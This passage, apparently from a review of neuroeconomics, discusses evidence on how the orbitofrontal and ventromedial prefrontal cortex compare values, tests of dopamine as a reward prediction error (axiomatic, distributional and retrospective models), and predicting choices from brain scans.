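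They also argue that the results contradict models in which attention shifts between options or the chooser accepts or rejects each offer in turn, because current during the first offer should then matter too. That holds if evidence starts to accumulate with the first offer. But if the first offer only sets a default, the comparison takes place when the second one appears, as in the good-based model. The experiment therefore does not rule out every sequential account.

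### Silencing parts of the rodent brain

To test whether mice can choose without OFC, Kuwabara and colleagues silenced its lateral orbital area, using light to excite the inhibitory cells there, while the mice chose between water and sugar water. In all seven mice the choice curve became shallower, and the relative value of the drinks varied erratically from one session to the next. In five of the seven, silencing also strengthened the tendency to favour one side, and a similar number became more influenced by their previous choice. The same light had no effect in three control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

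The virus carrying the protein had spread beyond the target area, so the team checked which area's infection best predicted the size of the deficit. Only infection of the lateral orbital area predicted it in the right direction, but the analysis compared twelve areas using five mice, which is far too few mice to establish which area was responsible. Silencing the area also cannot show whether it assigns values, compares them or does both.

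The same kind of experiment found no effect in rats. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between flavoured food pellets by touching a screen. They had silenced the lateral OFC in this task in an earlier study without effect, so they silenced the medial OFC instead. Over 50 sessions, the average indifference point was 1.65 pellets both with the silencing light on and with it off, with a 95% interval of 1.56 to 1.74 for the light-on trials. The steepness of the choice curves changed by about 1%. The experiment would have detected a shift in preferences of about a tenth.

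The rats' preferences also remained transitive. If one pellet of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth 1.5 of C, then one of A should be worth three of C. The rats' indifference points roughly followed this rule with and without the light. The light did silence cells, because the same treatment made rats give up sooner in another task, where each reward required more lever presses than the one before.

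Kuwabara and colleagues criticise the earlier, lateral experiment on rats because its researchers tested the rats' choices before running the control task that proved the silencing worked. The virus therefore had more time to spread the protein before the control task than before the choice tests. This objection applies less well to the medial experiment, which began seven or eight weeks after the injections and showed no trend over the next eight weeks.

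Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can support a well-practised choice, so that no single one is essential. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, tested rats that had little practice with the choices themselves. The rats learned about pictures that stood for different amounts of blackcurrant or lemon drink one at a time, and saw pairs of pictures only during the tests. The researchers silenced one area or pathway while the pictures were on screen:

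| Silenced | Rats | Choosing the larger drink | Flavour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 12 | Less accurate | Disrupted |
| Dorsomedial striatum | 6 | Less accurate | Unchanged |
| OFC fibres in dorsomedial striatum | 7 | Less accurate | Unchanged |
| Prelimbic cortex | 7 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| OFC fibres in mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

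When a single picture appeared and the rat had only one possible response, silencing OFC made no difference, and the rat still responded faster for larger drinks. The deficit therefore did not come from failing to see the pictures or remember what they stood for. Rats kept their flavour preferences when OFC lost its connection to the dorsomedial striatum, which is involved in goal-directed movement, so information about flavour must take some other route.

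Recordings from both regions support the idea that the choice passes from OFC to the striatum. A classifier could predict the rat's choice of side earlier from OFC activity than from striatal activity. OFC led by 24 ± 23 milliseconds (mean ± standard error) on trials where the rat chose the larger drink, and the striatum led by 45 ± 27 milliseconds on trials where it chose the smaller one. The order differed significantly between the two kinds of trial, but these averages are too uncertain to show that OFC leads on every correct choice.

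Practice may explain why silencing OFC mattered for these rats and not for the earlier ones. It cannot fully explain the differences in results, because the mice had also chosen between the two drinks over many sessions. The experiments also differed in species, the part of OFC silenced and how completely the light silenced it.

These experiments are better evidence on whether OFC matters than on which architecture is right, because each option always had its own side. The recordings are more informative about the architecture. In mice, most cells with value signals tracked the offer on their own side of the head, so the two hemispheres may compete to decide. In rats, activity in both OFC and the striatum mainly reflected the two sides and their rewards. Gore and colleagues conclude that rodent OFC chooses between actions, whereas monkey OFC chooses between goods. The difference may be due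 to the species or the tasks, since their rats moved freely and had to walk to a side, while the monkeys sat still.

### Damage to the human vmPFC

In people, the best causal evidence comes from patients with brain damage, because magnetic stimulation mostly reaches the surface of the brain and vmPFC lies deep between the hemispheres. If vmPFC were the only place where the brain puts all options on a common scale and compares them, patients with damage there should choose almost at random. In *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) reviewed group studies of patients with damage confined to vmPFC and found much milder effects.

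Some studies reported that patients with vmPFC damage chose differently when a question was repeated, or chose A over B, B over C and C over A. These effects were small, and other studies did not find them. One study found that the patients' preferences varied more over time but were still fundamentally transitive. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that vmPFC keeps valuations stable, and that other areas, including the ventral striatum, can compensate when it is damaged.

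Studies of patience and risk-taking also disagree. Some found that patients with vmPFC damage discount delayed rewards more steeply, and others found no difference from healthy people. Several reported that patients take more risks, others reported no change, and one found more risk-taking for losses and less for gains. Noisier choices may explain part of this disagreement. If damage makes choices noisier without changing preferences, someone who would have waited for the larger reward on 80% of trials may now wait on 65% and look less patient, while someone who would have waited on 20% may now wait on 35% and look more patient. The apparent effect of the damage then depends on which choices the experimenter offers.

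In choices between options with several attributes, patients with vmPFC damage weighted the features of artworks differently from other people, but not the features of houses. Recent studies suggest that the damage matters most when an option's worth depends on a particular combination of features. Suppose that someone likes a red tie with a blue shirt and a blue tie with a red shirt, but dislikes a tie and shirt of the same colour. This person has to evaluate each outfit as a whole, because adding separate scores for ties and shirts cannot reproduce these preferences. The two liked outfits contain the same ties and shirts as the two disliked ones, so both pairs would have the same total score.

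Comparing attributes one at a time works when an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, but fails when the value depends on how the attributes fit together. A brain that relied on this method would still need some way to value whole options. Perkins and Rich suggest that choices between options with no attributes in common may also need integrated values, and note that the evidence that such values are compared is stronger for vmPFC than for OFC. Damage to vmPFC would then leave many everyday choices intact but impair those that depend on how attributes fit together.

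## Learning values: the reward prediction error and its axiomatic test

Comparing two options requires some estimate of how good each one is, and people and animals get most of these estimates from experience. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have described such learning with a simple rule:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward.

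Suppose a tone precedes 8 drops of juice, a monkey starts with a value of 0 for the tone, and the learning rate α is 0.5. On the first trial the error is 8 and the value rises to 4. On the second the error is 4 and the value rises to 6, and on the third the error is 2 and the value rises to 7. If no juice arrives on the fourth trial, the error is −7 and the value drops to 3.5.

The value is a weighted average of past rewards. With α at 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A lower α spreads the weight over more trials, which gives steadier estimates when rewards vary at random but makes the learner slower to notice a real change. The same error can also adjust the tendency to repeat an action without the learner storing any value.

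The rule treats a trial as a single event. Temporal-difference learning, which Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed in the early 1980s, applies it from moment to moment:

error = reward now + γ × value of the next moment − value of the current moment

The value of a moment is now the total reward expected from then on. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In a review of reinforcement learning, Yael Niv describes the goal as optimising a long-term measure of total reward.

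To see how this works, split each trial into a tone, a wait and the juice, and let γ be 1 and α be 0.5:

| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After many trials | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 8 | 0 | −8 |

After the first trial, the wait has a value of 4. On the second trial, the tone therefore leads to something better than expected, and the error of 4 at the start of the wait raises the tone's value to 2. Over many trials, the error moves from the juice back to the tone. It stays there because the monkey cannot predict when the next tone will come.

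### What dopamine neurons do

The last two rows of the table match recordings from midbrain neurons that release dopamine and send signals to the striatum and frontal cortex. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in thirsty monkeys that were learning to associate a tone with fruit juice. As Caplin and Dean recount, the neurons at first responded to the juice but not to the tone. After learning, they responded to the tone but not to the juice, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual level when the juice was due. These findings challenged the view, once held by many neuroscientists, that dopamine simply conveyed reward.

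In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this is the error signal that temporal-difference learning needs. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, also cite a 2006 experiment in which interventions on the dopamine system changed how fast people seemed to learn. The match is not exact, however, because dopamine cells fire only about five times a second at rest and so have little room to signal a bad surprise by firing less.

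Other researchers have argued that dopamine signals how striking an event is (its salience), how much an animal wants something rather than how much it likes it, or where the animal should direct its attention.

### Two unknowns in one test

Testing the prediction-error hypothesis means comparing dopamine with the difference between reward and expected reward. Researchers can't observe either quantity directly, so they usually make assumptions about both. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, gives the example of a 2003 brain-scanning study by John O'Doherty and colleagues. The study set the reward equal to people's ratings of how much they liked a juice, used a temporal-difference model to generate the expectations, and looked for brain activity that correlated with the resulting errors.

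If no region follows the calculated errors, the hypothesis may be false, but the ratings, the learning rule or the learning rate may also be wrong. If a region does follow them, it may be tracking only reward. Suppose that each reward is either 0 or 8 drops at random and the learning rate α is 0.1. The expectation stays near 4, so the error is close to the reward minus 4, and its correlation with the reward is 0.97. When Caplin and Dean simulated a published experiment, they found that reward alone and the errors from two different learning rules traced almost the same line.

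The best-fitting of several models may still be wrong, because the right one may not be among them. A researcher who favours salience can also usually redefine it to fit the data.

### Three axioms

Caplin and Dean borrowed their solution from revealed preference. They worked out what must be true of the dopamine response if it encodes a reward prediction error, without assuming how much people like each prize or what they expect.

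Let D(z, L) be the response when prize z comes from lottery L. In the weakest version of the hypothesis, each prize has a reward and each lottery has an expected reward, and the response depends only on these two numbers. It rises with the reward, falls with the expected reward, and is always the same when the two are equal. Any such response satisfies three axioms, where z and w are prizes that both lotteries, L and M, can yield:

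- **Prize axiom.** The ranking of prizes does not depend on the lottery. If D(z, L) > D(w, L), then D(z, M) > D(w, M).
- **Lottery axiom.** The ranking of lotteries does not depend on the prize. If D(z, L) > D(z, M), then D(w, L) > D(w, M).
- **Certainty axiom.** Fully expected prizes give equal responses. D(z, z for certain) = D(w, w for certain).

Take two prizes, winning $5 and losing $5, and lotteries with a 25% or 75% chance of winning. The table shows five hypothetical sets of responses:

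| Responses | Win at 25% | Loss at 25% | Win at 75% | Loss at 75% | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three axioms | 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Fail the prize axiom | 16 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Fail the lottery axiom | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Fail the certainty axiom | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Fail the prize and lottery axioms | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

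The top row is 10 + 8 × (result − chance of winning), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the second row, winning produces a larger response than losing at 25% but a smaller one at 75%, so winning would have to be both more and less rewarding than losing. In the third row, the responses to wins imply that people expected more from the 75% lottery than from the 25% lottery, but the responses to losses imply that they expected less. The fourth row is a signal that tracks reward and does not depend on expectations. The bottom row is a salience signal, which is larger for less likely results, whether good or bad.

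*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) explains that the converse also holds when there are only two prizes. If the responses satisfy the axioms, some set of rewards and expectations accounts for them. With three prizes, this can fail. If an experiment used only lotteries over two prizes at a time, the response could be larger for x than for y, for y than for z, and for z than for x without violating the prize axiom, because no pair of prizes would appear in two lotteries. Caplin and Dean therefore add two technical conditions for the general case.

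Failing the axioms rules out every prediction-error model, whatever its learning rule, but passing is weaker evidence. For example, suppose the response is 12 to a win and 4 to a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, 16 and 8 when the chance is 75%, and 10 when either result is certain. These responses satisfy the axioms, but they imply that people expected more from the lottery with the lower chance of winning. Researchers therefore also need to check that the implied rewards and expectations make sense.

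### Which brain signals pass

Caplin, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Beliefs and Rewards*, ran the first formal test of this kind. Twelve people in a scanner chose between lotteries in which they could win or lose $5, with chances of winning from 0 to 100%, and then saw the result. Over 2,975 trials, the BOLD signal in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum rich in dopamine receptors, satisfied all three axioms. The rewards and expectations implied by the signal were also sensible.

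The team found evidence that the accumbens signal combines separate responses to positive and negative errors, which differ in size and timing. A signal that rose only for positive errors would fail the lottery axiom, because its response to a loss would be the same for every lottery. So a region can pass the axioms even if none of its cells does. The BOLD signal also reflects much more than dopamine, so this test shows that some prediction-error model fits the accumbens, but not that dopamine neurons supply the error.

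In the same year, Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher applied the test to several brain regions. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex passed. Activity in the anterior insula failed, so it can't be a reward prediction error, whatever values are assigned to rewards and expectations. Further analysis suggested that this activity was related to salience, consistent with the meta-analysis of value signals, in which the anterior insula responded to both large gains and large losses. Correlating activity with a single fitted model could have missed this difference between the insula and the other regions.

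Researchers have since used the axioms to identify other signals that only resemble prediction errors. In EEG recordings, the voltage over the front of the head differs between good and bad results about a quarter of a second after people see them, and many researchers interpret this difference as a prediction error. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, point out that the difference between the responses to wins and losses can vary with probability even if only one of the responses does, so it cannot test the lottery axiom. They recorded EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, while 17 people gambled for £1 stakes. The separate EEG responses to wins and losses did not satisfy the axioms, but an MEG signal about 320 milliseconds after the result did. Separate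 signals for the result and its probability emerged earlier, at about 200 milliseconds, as expected if the brain computes the error from these two parts. However, the team found the 320-millisecond signal by searching all the sensors with a lenient statistical threshold, so it needs a replication.

Mathieu Roy and his colleagues combined the axioms with a task in which people learned to avoid pain, and traced prediction errors to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain structure that helps to control pain. By contrast, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) studied bodily reactions in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*. They analysed sweating, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing in eight earlier experiments with 264 people, and ran a new experiment in which 29 people saw cues that led to an electric shock 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. All four measures responded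 to shocks, and the older experiments also showed a weaker response when an expected shock failed to come. But none of the measures rose or fell steadily with the probability of a shock, as they would if they reflected either a prediction error or pure surprise. The team could not test the certainty axiom because no cue always led to a shock.

### What the responses measure

Caplin and Dean show that even a signal that passes the axiomatic test gives only an ordinal scale of rewards, so a response twice as large does not imply an error twice as large. The response measures differences in reward only if it depends solely on the algebraic difference between the reward and the expectation, which is a stronger condition that can be tested separately. Schultz (2015) describes dopamine responses as utility prediction errors, which requires the stronger condition because it treats the size of the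 response as meaningful.

If the condition holds, the signal could provide information that choices do not. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues aim to infer people's preferences and expectations from prediction-error signals in the striatum.

The axioms also assume that expectations stay fixed during the experiment. Participants in the accumbens and MEG studies saw the odds on the screen, so those studies could not show how expectations form. Dean suggests extra conditions for a learning signal, such as that replacing a past reward with a better one should lower the response to the next reward, and that this effect should be smaller the further back the replacement is. The learning rule at the start of this section satisfies both conditions, since it gives older rewards less weight.

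### Cells with different expectations

Temporal-difference learning gives each moment one value, the average reward expected. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind showed that artificial agents played video games better if they learned the whole distribution of possible rewards. In 2020, Will Dabney and his colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard proposed that dopamine neurons also encode this distribution.

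In their model, each cell has its own expected value and separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. Suppose a tone brings 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A cell with a learning rate of 0.2 for both kinds of error settles at a value of 5. A cell with 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones settles at 7.5, where upward steps of 0.3 × 2.5 balance downward steps of 0.1 × 7.5. A cell with those two rates swapped settles at 2.5. If the tone then brings 6 drops, the cell at 2.5 has an error of 3.5 and the cell at 7.5 has an error of −1.5.

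If all the cells shared one value, they would all switch from firing less to firing more at the same amount of juice. In recordings from mice, Dabney's team found that the cells switched at different amounts. Those that switched at larger amounts also responded more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, as the model predicts. The team could also estimate the distribution of rewards from the cells' responses. The recordings covered only a few dozen cells, and cells might differ in both respects for other reasons, but the model specifically predicts that the two are linked, and a model with a single shared value does not.

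The scanning experiments could not have detected such a code. With only two prizes, a higher chance of winning raises the value in every cell, so all the cells rank the lotteries in the same order and their sum satisfies the axioms. The lotteries need to vary in spread to reveal the differences between cells. For example, a cell that settles at 2.5 for a coin flip between 0 and 10 drops ranks the flip below a sure 5 drops, while one that settles at 7.5 ranks it above.

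### Learning backwards from the reward

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and her colleagues argued that dopamine in the striatum does not signal prediction errors at all. In their model, the animal does not learn how often a reward follows a cue. It learns how often the cue came before a reward, and updates this figure only when a reward arrives. It then works out the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

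If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, P(cue given reward) is 100%. Tones are ten times as common as rewards, so the predicted chance of a reward after a tone is one tenth of that, or 10%. Dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and so controls when and how much the animal learns. In one of the team's experiments, mice received sugar water at unpredictable times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. A prediction error should not grow this way, because experience could only make the mice expect the sugar water more.

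Both models explain why the dopamine response moves from the juice to the tone, so researchers have looked for experiments in which their predictions differ:

| Experiment | Temporal-difference learning | Retrospective learning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rewards arrive after a cue of their own | Response to the original cue stays the same | Response to the original cue falls |
| Tones and rewards come ten times further apart | About as many pairings needed to learn | A tenth as many pairings needed |
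| The reward sometimes fails to come during learning | Dopamine dips no later than the response to the cue appears | Dip appears well after the response to the cue |
| After the cue stops working, rewards come without it | Animals later relearn the cue quickly | Animals later relearn the cue slowly |

The prediction in the left-hand column for the last experiment comes from an extended model in which animals store separate values for different hidden situations, such as "the tone works" and "the tone has stopped working". The simple rule keeps only one value for the tone and lowers it to zero, so relearning should take as long as the original learning did, but animals usually relearn much faster.

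In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues at Harvard taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second odour signalled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The original odour preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases, so the retrospective model wrongly predicts that both responses will fall even when the extra rewards are signalled.

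Temporal-difference learning can explain the results because it calculates the error at the odour as the value just after the odour minus the value just before. If the odour is worth 6 and the interval between trials is worth 0, the error is 6. Unannounced rewards might raise the value of the interval to 2, which lowers the error to 4, whereas announced rewards mostly raise the value of the odour that precedes them. This explanation works only if the model represents the interval suitably. Qian's team showed that a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar representation that the researchers had not built in.

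Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every reward then still follows a cue of the shared kind, which protects the original association. As evidence, they cite how quickly Qian's mice learned the second odour. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the retrospective model, just as the representation of the interval adds one to temporal-difference learning. They also report that their own mice eventually learned to treat the cues separately. If Qian's mice would do so too, the retrospective model predicts that a longer version of the experiment should eventually weaken the response to the original odour, whereas temporal-difference learning predicts no change.

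### Ten times fewer pairings

The experiment on spacing gave a clearer result. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them sugar water. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice with 600 seconds needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 pairings in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group, so both groups needed about the same total time.

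With a learning rate of 0.01, the learning rule takes about 91 trials to bring the value to 60% of the reward. With a rate of 0.1, it takes about 9. The results therefore look as if the learning rate were proportional to the time between rewards. This pattern held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds. With an hour between trials, mice learned after 3.6 pairings, fewer than at any other gap but more than the 1.3 that strict proportionality predicts.

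The retrospective model implies this proportion. To apply Bayes' rule correctly, the animal must estimate P(cue given reward) and P(reward)/P(cue) over the same past period. It updates P(cue given reward) only at rewards, so when rewards are rarer, each one must change the estimate more. Temporal-difference learning gives no reason for the learning rate to depend on the time between rewards.

Burke and colleagues tested other explanations for the advantage of long gaps between trials. Mice with 60-second gaps learned no faster with six trials a day than with fifty, so having few daily trials did not explain it. Staying in the apparatus for 55 minutes after the last trial did not speed up learning significantly either. When they filled the long gaps with other tones, mice still learned in about nine pairings.

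They also lengthened the time between rewards, but not between tones, by rewarding only half of the tones. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice rewarded for every tone. This is hard to explain if the time between tones sets the learning rate. When one tone in ten was rewarded, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the mice with 600-second gaps.

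Spacing alone does not rule out prediction errors, because a researcher can add the same proportion to temporal-difference learning. When Burke and colleagues did so, its goodness-of-fit score improved from 445.5 to 352.7 (lower is better), close to the retrospective model's 347.2. The adjusted model still wrongly predicted that mice trained with wide spacing would need more total time. The main argument for the retrospective model is that the proportion follows from it, whereas researchers had to add it to temporal-difference learning to match the data.

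Temporal-difference learning has a harder time explaining when the dopamine dip emerges during training. In the earlier table, the wait has a value of 7 after three trials and the tone a value of only 4, so leaving out the juice on the next trial should produce a dip larger than the response to the tone. But in the mice rewarded after half of the tones, the response to the tone emerged after 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. Dips are harder to detect because they are small, but the response to the tone had reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its own. A model that learned the timing of rewards only after learning that the tone predicts them could produce this order, as Burke and colleagues accept.

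### Rewards that erase a memory

Jeong and colleagues tested the prediction about relearning with two tones, A and B, that each led to sugar water half the time. One group of mice then heard only tone A, without rewards, until they stopped licking. A second group heard tone A without rewards, mixed with tone B, which still led to sugar water half the time. Next, tone B stopped leading to sugar water in both groups, and finally both tones led to sugar water again. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned it. In the retrospective model, each reward after tone B was a reward without tone A, so it weakened the memory that tone A comes before rewards.

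In another group, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice later relearned tone A quickly, which suggests that the memory loss depended on dopamine at the time of the reward. But the light pushed dopamine below baseline, so it may have added a negative signal as well as removing a positive one. The mice also licked less in response to both tones during the treatment.

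One version of the hidden-situations model could explain the difference between the first two groups. The second group kept receiving rewards while tone A went unrewarded, so under this model the situation counts as unchanged and the original value of tone A falls. To rule out this explanation, Jeong and colleagues separated the two experiences in time. Mice heard only tone A, without rewards, for five days, as the first group had, and then had sessions with only tone B and its rewards. Under the hidden-situations model, the first five days should have preserved the memory of tone A, but these mice were slow to relearn tone A and quick to relearn tone B. Rewards had weakened the memory of a tone the mice were no longer hearing, whereas a standard prediction-error rule changes only the values of cues and situations the animal is currently experiencing.

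## Predicting choices from neural measurements

Most of the experiments so far start from choices or rewards and look for neural activity that matches them. If people choose by comparing value signals, researchers should also be able to measure the signals first and predict the choices. Such predictions would be most useful when there are no choices to observe, as with a product not yet on sale. They are also easier to check than an inference from an active region to a mental state such as fear, because researchers can compare them with what the person eventually chooses.

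Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, treat predicting choices from brain activity as a problem in econometrics, the branch of statistics economists use to estimate their models. They ask how much of the randomness in the predictions comes from the chooser and how much from measurement.

### Adding a scanner to random utility

A random utility model adds noise to a value that nobody observes, but Webb and colleagues make this value a neural quantity that researchers can measure, at least in principle. On any one occasion, the utility of option A is

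U(A) = v(A) + ν(A) + η(A)

where v(A) is the average value signal for A, ν(A) is its fluctuation from one occasion to the next, and η(A) is noise that enters later, when the brain compares the options. If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = Φ( (v(A) − v(B)) / σ )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the combined noise in the comparison, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This is the probit rule, which differs from the logit rule only in the assumed shape of the noise.

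A scanner measures the value signal indirectly. Webb and colleagues assume that the BOLD signal for A is

B(A) = a + γ × v(A) + error

where γ is the strength of the link. The constant a cancels when the researcher subtracts one option's signal from the other's. Without error, P(A) would be Φ(w × (B(A) − B(B))), with a weight w of 1/(γσ). If w is 0.5, a difference of 1 in the signal gives a 69% chance of choosing A, and a difference of 2 gives 84%.

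The two kinds of noise lead to the same choices but have different implications for the chooser's welfare. If all the randomness comes from ν, someone who picks the apple on Monday and the orange on Tuesday gets the fruit they value more each day. If some of it comes from η, some of their choices are mistakes. Separating the two requires measurements at more than one stage of the decision, which Webb and colleagues did not have. They cite an estimate from research on perception that less than 10% of the randomness comes from the later stage, but this may not hold for preferences.

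### Why error shrinks the weight

Suppose that in half of the pairs, brain activity is truly 1 unit higher for the left-hand good, and people choose that good 80% of the time. In the other half it is truly 1 unit lower, and they choose the left-hand good 20% of the time. Each unit therefore changes the probability by 30 percentage points. Now suppose that the scanner adds an error of +1 or −1 at random:

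| Measured difference | True difference | Left-hand good chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always 1 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 or −1, equally often | 50% |
| −2 | Always −1 | 20% |

The probability now rises by 60 points over 4 units, or 15 points per unit, which is half the true figure. In an ordinary linear regression, error multiplies the weight by the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the measured ones, which is 1/2 in this example. The probit rule is not linear, but error shrinks its weight towards zero too.

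The same error does much less harm when researchers look for value signals by regressing brain activity on value. The average measurement is still 1 for the pairs with a true difference of 1 and −1 for the others, so the estimated slope is correct, though less certain.

The smaller weight is right for predicting choices from other scans with equally large measurement errors. It is misleading when used to judge how strongly activity and choice are related or when applied to more precise measurements. It can also make a region that carries value look irrelevant.

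### Twenty goods in a scanner

Webb and colleagues applied their model to data that Ifat Levy and her colleagues published in 2011. Twelve people in a scanner saw 20 goods 12 times each. The goods included CDs, DVDs, books, posters, stationery and five lottery tickets. On one viewing of each good, they had to choose between it and some money, which kept them alert, and the researchers used the data from the other 11 viewings. Outside the scanner, the participants then chose between the two goods in each of the 190 possible pairs, twice per pair. They had not known that they would make these choices.

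The researchers used parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum that had responded more to winning money than to losing it in a separate task. They ranked the goods by average signal and predicted that people would choose the higher-ranked good in each pair. These predictions were correct for 56% of choices with the prefrontal signal and 55% with the striatal signal. Predictions from a control region in the visual cortex were no better than chance.

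These figures are well below the accuracy that the consistency of people's own choices would allow. People chose differently the second time in only 9.3% of pairs, so someone who knew every preference could have predicted about 95% of the choices.

Prediction accuracy rose with the gap between the goods' ranks, reaching 83% for choices between the goods with the strongest and weakest signals. Each person had only one such pair and chose from it twice, so this figure comes from 24 choices and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The overall trend is more reliable, and it suggests that both the size and the direction of a difference in the signal help predict choices, as the random utility model requires.

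Webb and colleagues also found that, in both value regions, a larger difference in the signal went with a higher probability of choosing the favoured good. Their model fitted better than one that used only the ranks. People also switched less often when the difference in prefrontal signal was larger, but they switched in only about 10% of pairs even when the two signals were equal. If equal signals meant equal values, people would have chosen at random and switched half the time. Many goods with equal signals must therefore have differed in value.

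### Estimating the error from repeated choices

Repeated choices make it possible to estimate the measurement error, because the error in a measured difference is the same both times someone chooses from a pair, whereas the noise in the choice is new each time. Webb and colleagues estimated that the error had a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the choice noise. Accounting for the error raised the estimated weight on the signal from 0.24 to 1.16 in the prefrontal cortex and from 0.69 to 3.32 in the striatum.

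The scanner was not necessarily responsible for all of this error, because the method counts as error any stable influence on a person's choice between two goods that the measured signal misses, including real preferences that the region does not encode. The estimate mostly reflects how consistently people chose. It was just as large for the visual cortex, whose signal had no significant relationship with choice. Scans with no information would give nearly the same figure, because with stable differences 4.7 times as large as the choice noise, people would switch their choice in about 9% of pairs, as these people did.

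The error's standard deviation, 4.73 times that of the choice noise, also explains the fivefold rise in the weight. The original model measures the weight relative to the error and the choice noise together, and the corrected model measures it relative to the choice noise alone. The combined standard deviation is √(1 + 4.73²), or 4.83, times that of the choice noise, and dividing the corrected weight of 1.16 by 4.83 gives the original weight of 0.24. The two models therefore imply the same probabilities for a new pair of goods whose error is unknown. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their correction removes only part of the bias, and treat their estimate of the error as an upper bound.

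### Prices and star ratings

A brain scan is more useful for prediction if it adds something to cheaper information. Webb and colleagues compared the prefrontal signal with each good's price and its average star rating on Amazon. Their models predicted that people would choose whichever good had a probability above 50%:

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rank of the prefrontal signal | 56% |
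| Prefrontal signal, weighted separately for each person | 60.3% |
| Price and star rating | 65.4% |
| Price, star rating and prefrontal signal | 71.0% |

Correcting for measurement error left the 60.3% success rate unchanged, because it altered the predicted probabilities but not which good had the higher one. The improvement from 56% came from three people whose fitted weights were negative, so the model predicted that they would choose the good with the weaker signal. None of these weights differed significantly from zero, and a value signal should not reverse sign in some people. Webb and colleagues report that their results held up when they fitted the models to half of the data and predicted the rest.

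Price and star ratings therefore predicted choices better than the scans, which cost about $50,000 to collect. But a product's price and star rating are the same for everyone, so they cannot reflect one person's unusual tastes. Adding the neural signal improved the predictions, which suggests that the scans captured some of these individual preferences. A person's own ratings might capture them more cheaply.

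### Asking people instead

An earlier shopping experiment allows a comparison with people's stated preferences. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 people who saw a product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, and then decided whether to buy it. The nucleus accumbens was more active for products that people liked. When the price was too high, activity rose in the insula and fell in the medial prefrontal cortex.

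Signals from these three regions, all measured before the decision, predicted purchases with 60% accuracy on held-out data, against a chance level of 50%. People bought only about 30% of the products, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 70% of the time. The 60% is therefore impressive only if the test weights purchases and refusals equally.

After the scan, people reported how much they liked each product and what they would have paid for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit of a model predicting purchases was 0.528 using these reports, 0.105 using the brain signals, and 0.533 using both. All three brain signals had significant weights in the combined model, so they added some information to the reports, but they hardly improved the fit. The comparison may overstate how well the reports predict purchases, because people gave them after deciding and may have adjusted them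 to match what they had bought.

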